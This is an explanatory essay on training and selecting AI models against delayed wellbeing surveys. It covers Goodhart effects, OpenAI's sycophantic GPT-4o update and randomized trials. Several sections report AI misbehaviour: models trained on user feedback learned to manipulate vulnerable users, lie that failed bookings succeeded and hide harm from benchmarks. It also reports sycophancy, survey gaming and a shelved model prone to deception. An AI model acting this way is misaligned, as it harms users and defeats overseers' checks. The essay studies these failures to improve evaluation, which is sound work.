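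A reward model trained to predict survey totals may be badly wrong about some unusual kind of response, and averaging over users doesn't remove the error. Because it gives the same response the same score every time, RL can train the assistant to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

The labels behind that reward model also contain far more noise. Suppose, generously, that one response typically moves a person's survey total by 0.01 standard deviations. Real differences between responses would then account for about one ten-thousandth of the variance in survey totals. To find out how much of the reward model's predicted gain is real, a developer would have to run a new randomized test of the trained model against the untrained one and compare the change in survey totals with the prediction.

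### Extremal effects

Anderson and colleagues' example of the user who keeps asking for reassurance can show how a proxy fails at the extremes. In a version with invented numbers, x reassuring replies a week change life satisfaction by 0.02x − 0.001x² standard deviations. The benefit rises to a peak of 0.1 standard deviations at ten replies a week, then shrinks, and more than twenty replies do harm.

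The developer doesn't know this curve. The developer's existing versions give between zero and four reassuring replies a week, and the curve is almost straight in that range. A line through the curve's values at zero and four replies has a slope of 0.016. For thirty replies a week, the line predicts a gain of 0.48, but the true effect is a loss of 0.3.

A developer who uses the survey to choose among the existing versions can at worst release the one with four replies, and its measured benefit is real. Training on the line instead will push the model towards thirty replies. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where someone fits a simple relationship to a system before anyone optimizes it, and optimization then moves the system to where the missing terms matter. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical outputs avoid extremal effects, but optimizing too hard leaves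 the typical range.

The relationship between a measure and wellbeing can also change beyond some point, even if the developer has learned it correctly for the ordinary range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. Psychologists developed life-satisfaction questionnaires among people who mostly confided in other people. Someone who has let their friendships lapse and talks to an assistant for six hours a day might sincerely report being satisfied, but the answer may not mean what it would have meant in 1985.

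Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main reason their gold scores eventually fell while proxy scores kept rising. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, a reward model learns to reward length without limit. They had this problem in other experiments, where optimized models gave very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

They also calculate that if a developer divides an RL run into k equal stretches and trains a new reward model on fresh data before each, the fitted RL curve predicts a final gold score that is higher by βd·log k, where d is the total distance and β is the constant that governs the decline. This assumes that the constants stay the same across stretches and that the distances add up. Refreshing the reward model does not reduce regressional effects. Developers can refresh it often when they use ordinary ratings, but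 only about four times a year when an outcome takes 90 days to arrive.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and deontological if it scores actions directly. By that definition, life satisfaction after 90 days is a consequentialist objective, and a rating of a reply's honesty is a deontological one. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimizes almost any fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because reaching very bad outcomes takes great competence.

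Marklund and colleagues argue that to specify a safe objective, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what is good. Survey totals provide little of this information. A total has only 31 possible values, so a thousand completed questionnaires carry at most about 5,000 bits, and much of that is noise. The theorem concerns far more capable agents and far more complete optimization than a modest RL run on a chat assistant, so it can't be used to estimate the danger here. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, not just safe ones. As in the reassurance example, the best amount of optimization can therefore be above zero, but the theorem can't be used to find that amount for a wellbeing survey.

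Selection is exposed to extremal effects when a candidate is already extreme for some other reason. For example, heavy training on thumbs-up ratings might make version D give thirty reassuring replies a week, which is outside the familiar range. Version D could then win the survey comparison on satisfaction scores that are sincere but misleading. The developer can check for this before looking at any survey results by comparing each candidate's reply length, rate of agreement and hours of use with those of earlier versions. It can also collect a second measure that would fail differently, such as how often people saw a friend last week. A version that raises satisfaction but lowers contact with friends deserves a closer look.

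During training, the developer would save copies of the model at several points and test them on real users. In an extremal failure, the predicted total would keep rising after the actual totals had levelled off. With a 90-day survey, the results would arrive three months late, so the developer would need to stop the run and wait for them.

### Causal effects

Some things accompany good outcomes without causing them. Suppose half of an assistant's users have close friends and average 27 on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, while the other half have none and average 22. Users with close friends mention weekend plans in 40% of their conversations, and the others in 10%.

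When weekend plans come up in a conversation, the user has an 80% chance of having close friends, and the average survey total is 26. When they don't, the chance is 40% and the average is 24. A reward model that learns to predict survey totals from the text of conversations will therefore predict two extra points for any conversation that mentions weekend plans. RL can raise the predicted score by training the assistant to ask every user about their weekend, even though asking doesn't give them close friends. Two points is ten times the 0.2-point spread in true effects between versions, so this spurious signal could easily outweigh the real ones.

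In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, friendship is a shared cause of the metric and the goal. They also describe cases where somebody intervenes on a step between the goal and the metric, or sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters test scores. Gao and colleagues again use the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, and a reward model that has learned to favour length will then lead to padded answers.

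Random assignment protects selection from most of this, because a version can't win by attracting people who are already content. But it doesn't show why a version won. If version C wins and also gives the shortest replies, the developer may conclude that short replies are good for people and shorten them further in the next version. C may have won for another reason, such as being franker about bad plans. To find out, the developer can build two versions that differ only in reply length and randomly assign users to them.

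RL on actual outcomes also has partial protection against Goodhart's law, because a language model samples its replies at random. If it sometimes asks about the weekend and sometimes doesn't in otherwise identical conversations, that variation works like a small experiment, and on average the reply is rewarded only for what it causes. But that average is noisy, so a developer would be tempted to train a reward model on old conversations instead, which loses the protection. In both selection and training, a developer can test a trait by changing it alone, assigning it at random, and seeing whether the survey totals change.

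### Adversarial effects

An assistant can raise a wellbeing survey score without improving users' lives. In the week before the survey, it could remind people how far they have come, or how much worse other people have it. It could lower their expectations, which would make it easier for them to agree that "my life is close to my ideal". It could also make unhappy users less likely to fill in the survey, which would raise the average score.

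Some of this behavior is hard to tell apart from help, since a good friend might also suggest feeling grateful for what one has. This becomes a problem when the assistant suggests it because doing so raises survey scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial effects in terms of an agent with different goals. As an example, they give the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them for the reward. If a remark about gratitude on day 88 happened to correlate with higher totals, RL would make such remarks more common, and the model could end up acting as though it were trying to influence the survey, without having planned to. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models were.

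Selection doesn't train models to learn this behaviour, because the survey results never change the weights. A candidate could still have it by accident, or because it learned something similar from training on user ratings, and the survey would then favour it. With four candidates, that would require bad luck or a fault shared by the whole model family.

To check whether an assistant improves survey answers without improving wellbeing, a developer could have a separate organization send the survey on random dates unknown to the model. It could also compare response rates between versions and include a few factual questions about sleep or time spent with other people. In a smaller sample, with consent, it could ask a friend or relative how the person is doing. An assistant that improves only the answers should do better on the questions about feelings than on the others.

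### What models learned from user feedback

There is no published experiment on manipulation of a 90-day survey, but researchers have studied the same incentive with immediate ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled the ones that had gone especially well or badly with the user, and trained on those labels.

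They used four settings. In one, people talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The other two settings were advice about whether to try something risky and questions about politics.

The starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under this training.

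Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

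The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because when the model did something harmful, its reasoning almost always appealed to the user's wellbeing.

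The users were simulated, and some of their feedback was deliberately unrealistic. Williams and colleagues respond that the result needs only a small minority of real people to rate replies this way. That assumption seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how quickly a model would learn the same things from real ratings, which are much messier.

Delayed outcomes would remove some of these incentives. Williams and colleagues list several causes, including that users approve of a reply now and suffer for it later. Someone whom an assistant has encouraged to keep drinking may give a thumbs up that evening and a low life-satisfaction score three months later. A person with a fictitious plane ticket will also find out in time, though one ruined trip may barely affect their answers to a survey about life as a whole. Delay does not prevent an assistant from influencing the later answers. Williams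 and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve.

The 2% result is a problem for selection too, because an average can hide harm to a few people. Suppose one version lowers life satisfaction by half a standard deviation in 2% of its users and doesn't affect the rest. Its average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, half the standard error in a test with 2,500 users per version. The developer would have a better chance of detecting the harm if it had identified vulnerable users before the test. With 50 of them on each version, the difference of 0.5 would be just about detectable, with a standard error of 0.2. But the developer would have to guess correctly which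 users were vulnerable, whereas the model in the experiment learned to identify them through training.

A later experiment with real users shows why it matters that selection and training use different measures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained partly to receive Love reactions, which users can leave on a message. A live A/B test compared a baseline with two optimized versions, one moderate and one aggressive, on at least a million prompts each. The more weight training gave to Love reactions, the more of them users left. But when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the optimized models, particularly the aggressive one, had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like to leave Love reactions on goodbyes.

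A developer who chose among those three versions by their rate of Love reactions would have released the aggressive one. Although the A/B test was properly randomized and very large, it measured what training had already optimized. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies. A 90-day survey might also have helped, if its results had not been used in training.

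## What happened when ChatGPT's user feedback was used in both ways?

OpenAI made much the same mistake with ChatGPT in April 2025, on a far larger scale. It trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, released it partly because users liked it, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The episode shows what can happen when a developer trains and selects on nearly the same measure. It isn't evidence about whether delayed wellbeing outcomes work for training or selection, because all of the feedback was short-term.

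### OpenAI's account

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Afterwards, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

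The candidate generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI decided to launch the model because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' unease.

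The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In it, OpenAI promises to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could mean training on long-term satisfaction, selecting model versions by it, or both. Satisfaction with a product also differs from wellbeing, and may be easier to raise by flattery.

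### What the New York Times reported

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a November 2025 New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company selected among versions of the update. It reports that engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, narrowed them down to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and then ran an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

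The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member told the reporters that it had seemed off, too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

This warning is more specific than the one OpenAI described. Both accounts may be true, because a team can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a finding of the formal tests. But if the employees are right, some people at OpenAI could name the fault before launch, and the company gave the A/B results more weight than their warning.

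The accounts also differ on the replacement. OpenAI said it had gone back to an earlier version with more balanced responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was GG, from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback was also a choice among finished versions, and OpenAI chose one that was less sycophantic but still had the problem.

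### How much of the fault came from the reward?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH after the rollback and found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its public account, OpenAI is less definite and blames the combination of changes.

Training changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary reward signal scores a flattering reply 0.30 lower than a frank one (these numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its real weights). A new reward based on thumbs ratings scores the flattering reply 0.20 higher, and another training change adds 0.15. The frank reply still earns more with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply comes out 0.05 ahead and RL starts making flattery more common. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed the problem.

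The system prompt and the memory feature may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's system prompt, which supposedly included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI changed the system prompt as its first remedy. The new prompt reduced the flattery, but that doesn't prove the old one caused it. OpenAI has since written that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

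OpenAI could have measured the effect of the thumbs reward by retraining the model without it and changing nothing else. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions of the model. OpenAI reported no such experiment in either of its two explanations. The thumbs reward probably contributed, given employees' reports and what Williams and colleagues found when they trained models on simulated users' ratings, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

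### Why the A/B test approved it

The A/B test also measured return visits, which are different from the ratings that training had rewarded. But flattery can raise ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on all three.

A later experiment supports this. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study of 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make up with the other person. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it again. This suggests that a developer who chooses model versions by how often users return may favour ones that make people worse at repairing a quarrel,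 although wanting to return after one conversation is not the same as returning every day.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice. Suppose flattery alone raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 72%. With 1,000 ratings per version, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so the developer might dismiss the result as noise. With 100,000 ratings per version, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the same two-point lead is ten standard errors, too large to dismiss as noise.

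Nor did it help that selection applied little optimization pressure. Choosing among a handful of versions is fairly safe when bad ones are rare, but not when training has already made them common. Suppose each of five independent candidates has a 20% chance of being sycophantic, and a sycophantic one always beats the others in the A/B test. The winner then has a 67% chance of being sycophantic, so winning is a reason to suspect it. (OpenAI's candidates came from similar recipes and were hardly independent, so the true figure could be quite different.)

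The testers who did notice the problem relied on their own judgement of how an assistant should behave, which users' ratings don't determine. The same independence is the reason for keeping a measure out of training, although the testers' judgement was a very informal measure. One success doesn't show that it is reliable, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers have felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine.

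### What a 90-day survey could have caught

A 90-day survey started on the day the rollout began would have produced results on 23 July. Users complained about HH almost immediately, and OpenAI had decided by Sunday to withdraw it. A delayed outcome measured after release is therefore no use for catching a fault this obvious. Measuring it before release could have helped, but only if OpenAI had been willing to hold the update back for three months, longer than the usual gap between its updates.

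The survey would have been more useful for GG, which was the default from late March until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, apart from the few days of HH. A 90-day result would have arrived in late June, about six weeks before GPT-5. OpenAI would have needed to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the version before GG to interpret it. A bad result might have justified giving up some of GG's gains in mathematics and coding, although hundreds of millions of people would already have used GG for three months.

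OpenAI already had experience with this kind of study. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, came out five weeks before HH. The project included a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it is a reason to doubt that users returning every day is a good sign.

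It is hard to guess whether the survey would have counted against GG. People who apologize less may have worse relationships three months later, but people may also feel better if their assistant always takes their side. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. A commenter on an OpenAI executive's blog wrote that talking to GPT-4o had helped them come off an antidepressant and open up to their human friends. That is a single anecdote, but if many users felt this way, average life satisfaction could have been higher with the sycophantic version even after 90 days.

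The survey would almost certainly have missed the most serious harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The reports don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or which version was involved in each. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about two people in a test group of 2,500. If life satisfaction fell by three standard deviations for both of them, the group's average would fall by 0.0024 standard deviations, well within the standard error of 0.02. People in a crisis may also be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire. A developer would have a better chance of finding these people by looking for signs of distress in conversations, which OpenAI was not yet doing in the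 spring of 2025.

### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. If the first rule had been in force in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH. The rule still depends on someone being willing to block a version that users like.

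For GPT-5, OpenAI went further and trained against sycophancy directly, scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On offline tests, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. So OpenAI again trained on a property and then judged the result by measuring the same property. The card doesn't specify whether the same grader was used for both training and testing. If so, some of the improvement could reflect flattery that the grader now misses.

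Outside testing was somewhat reassuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But the director of the Stanford lab said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Tests of single responses are also weakest at detecting those patterns.

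In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Daily return visits were one of the measures on which HH had won. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

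Since then OpenAI has mostly improved its tests of what models say. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes simulations of extended conversations, which might catch some of the patterns that GPT-5 missed. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, for judging responses in realistic conversations. A developer can run tests like these before launch, without waiting months, but they don't measure how users are doing later. Simo, describing the company's product plans in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, wants ChatGPT to be the app that delivers the most value, not the one people spend the most time on, but also names no wellbeing outcome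 by which to judge it.

OpenAI has shown that it will hold back a model over its behaviour. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), this was because the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. Those results came from alignment tests, not from evidence about users' lives.

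OpenAI came closest to selecting on a delayed outcome with its video app, Sora. At the launch, Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over six months, should feel their lives were better for using it. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would close the service if those failed. This criterion is quite lenient, because the app could pass with 49% of its users feeling worse off. Users would also have to guess what their lives would have been like without the app, which a randomly assigned comparison group could have shown more reliably. The app lasted about six months. The blogger Reece (2026) attributed its closure to cost and distraction, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would have closed a popular service because of its users' answers.

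## Can delayed outcomes tell a better version from a worse one?

Randomized trials have found clear differences between versions of an assistant on outcomes close to its behaviour, such as how attached people become to it. Most of these trials have found no difference in general wellbeing, and the differences reported are around 0.05 standard deviations or smaller. A developer would need thousands of users per version to establish an effect that small, but far fewer to pick the better version more often than chance would.

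### Trials that changed the assistant

The closest thing to a developer's choice between versions is a trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It used five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in relationship-seeking, which included joking, claiming feelings and trying to form a bond with the user. A steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, made this trait stronger or weaker. The versions ranged from cold and formal (a multiplier of −1) to very warm (+1).

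Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned about 400 to each version. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Before and afterwards, they answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional health and social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions' effects was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both results are compatible with no difference.

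Wellbeing scores did not favor either the warm or the cold versions, but other outcomes differed. On 100-point scales, the warm versions left people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and made them see the AI as 14 points more like a friend than a tool. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer relying on first-session ratings would therefore have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warm versions. Appeal and attachment were highest at a multiplier of +0.5, so a test of only the two extremes would have missed the version with the strongest effect.

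*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, created mainly through prompting. Over three weeks, the 1,364 participants either had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with one of these versions or had none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The sycophantic group did not spend significantly less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them, and the three versions had similar effects on how good or bad people felt.

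In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions briefly, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. So a developer choosing by immediate preference would have picked the version that later left people less satisfied with their social lives. Selecting on delayed outcomes should prevent this kind of mistake. But social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers had also chosen topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

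The best evidence that a version can affect general wellbeing weeks later comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 2,302 British participants a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and surveyed them again two to three weeks later. Eight groups received personal advice from versions that differed in three prompt settings: more or less emphasis on safety, specific or general advice, and with or without the user's personal details. People whose version had their details scored 0.05 higher on a combined measure of wellbeing at follow-up (0.01 to 0.08). The other two settings made no detectable difference.

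This design uses participants efficiently. Each setting applied to half of the people who received advice, so every comparison had roughly 1,000 people on each side, although each of the eight versions had only about 250 users. But the benefit of personal details needs replicating before a developer relies on it, because only one of the three settings showed an effect and a single short conversation would have had to produce it. Kirk and colleagues also tested a form of personalization, giving some participants a model that remembered earlier conversations, and found no effect on emotional or social health after four weeks.

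OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab is harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation topic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in its March 2025 version, reports that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users at the end (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03), after adjusting for daily time spent with the chatbot.

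That adjustment is a problem because the mode affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. If a version harms people by keeping them talking longer, adjusting for time can hide the harm. The adjustment also means that the groups being compared no longer differed only by chance and assigned mode. A later version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned modes or topics. A developer should compare everyone assigned to each version, however much they used it.

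A developer also needs to run its versions at the same time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gave 992 people five daily conversations about relationships with a model that had either a memory of earlier sessions, a summary of the user's survey answers, or no information about them. It measured closeness, reliance and disclosure, not general wellbeing. People's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly through repeated use, whichever version they had. A developer who surveyed users only before and after a release could easily mistake a change like this for an effect of the new version.

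### Trials that changed the task, the amount of use or access

Results about what people discuss with AI, or whether they use it at all, give a sense of how far wellbeing scores can move, though they don't show which version to release. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or British policy. The emotional-topics group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01). Luettgau and colleagues found that advice conversations left people feeling worse immediately afterwards than chats about hobbies did (−0.09), but at follow-up the difference was only −0.02 and compatible with zero.

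The trial by Zhao and colleagues varied how much participants used AI. Two weeks without it reduced loneliness and increased social support but had no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

A product built for mental health can have larger effects. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. Six months of access to an AI-powered app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. Among university students in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the standardized effects were much smaller, at −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Both trials compared having an app with not having it. Differences between versions might also be easier to find among people in distress, because they have more room to improve, but neither trial tested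 this.

The trials that varied the model may underestimate a version's effects in ordinary use. Researchers usually fixed the topic and the schedule, so a version had little chance to change what people talked about or how long they stayed. Exposure was also short. Even at ten minutes a session, Kirk and colleagues' participants spent only about three and a half hours with their model. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that volunteers who know that researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users.

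### A larger trial on social media

The nearest precedent for comparing several versions over months comes from social media. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms for choosing and ordering posts against the platforms' own. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One algorithm promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources. Each of the five algorithms had between 1,312 and 1,444 users, and the control group had 2,729.

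The main analysis combined all five algorithms. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, but wellbeing did not change detectably. Four of the algorithms were meant to reduce polarization and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news, so the wellbeing result isn't very surprising. It suggests that a developer can't rely on a wellbeing survey to distinguish versions that differ mainly in other ways. Two of the algorithms, including the news one, also reduced hostility significantly on their own. So a trial of this size can sometimes detect the effect of an individual version, even on an outcome it was not designed to change.

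### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose a developer gives two versions to n users each and measures the outcome in standard deviations. Each average has a standard error of 1/√n, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(2/n). For the usual 5% significance test, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

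n = 15.7/d² users per version.

Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 requires about 6,300 users per version, and detecting d = 0.02 requires about 39,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number of users needed. The table applies the formula to the effects from these trials.

| Comparison | Effect (SD) | Users per group for 80% power | Approximate users per group in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic or neutral, social satisfaction (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.20 | 390 | 340 |
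| Two weeks or one day without AI, loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.10 | 1,600 | 310 |
| With or without personal details, wellbeing (Luettgau and colleagues) | 0.05 | 6,300 | 1,000 |
| Warm or cold, social health (Kirk and colleagues) | 0.04 (not significant) | 9,800 | 800 |
| New or existing post rankings, polarization (Stray and colleagues) | 0.03 | 17,000 | 7,000 and 2,700 |

Every trial was smaller than the formula requires. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.30, six times the personalization effect in the table. When a trial is too small to reliably detect the true effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated, so the real effects may be smaller than those listed.

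The trials were somewhat less underpowered than they look, because the researchers also surveyed people beforehand. Most of the variation in wellbeing comes from differences between people that existed when the study began, and adjusting for their first answers removes much of it. If first and last scores have a correlation of r, the number of users needed falls to 1 − r² of the original figure, or 36% when r is 0.8.

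Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health was ±0.05, whereas a comparison of that size would have an interval of about ±0.10 without adjustment. Halving the interval by adding participants instead would take four times as many. With the same precision per participant, a developer would need about 1,600 users per version to detect an effect of 0.05 and 10,000 to detect 0.02. Adjustment would probably help less over 90 days than over four weeks, since people's circumstances have more time to change.

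A large company could afford even the unadjusted sample sizes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 per algorithm. Each algorithm ended up with around 1,400 users, or roughly $36 per person. At that price, 6,300 users would cost about $225,000 per version, and 39,000 would cost about $1.4 million. A developer would also have to recruit extra people, because many drop out, and wait for the results before each release.

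### Choosing takes less data than proving

The sample sizes above are what it takes to show that two versions differ. A developer with two finished versions has to release one even without that evidence, and can choose the one with the higher average outcome.

The better version will score higher unless random error reverses the order. The chance that it scores higher is Φ(d√(n/2)), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the developer needs n = 1.4/d² users per version, about one eleventh of the number needed for 80% power. That is about 570 users at d = 0.05 and 3,500 at d = 0.02.

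| Users per version | d = 0.05: better version scores higher | d = 0.05: significantly higher | d = 0.02: better version scores higher | d = 0.02: significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 76% | 11% | 61% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 20% | 67% | 7% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 42% | 76% | 11% |
| 6,300 | 99.7% | 80% | 87% | 20% |

With 1,000 users per version and a true difference of 0.05, the better version scores higher 87% of the time, but the difference is statistically significant only 20% of the time. A developer who kept the old version until a new one scored significantly higher would usually miss an improvement of this size.

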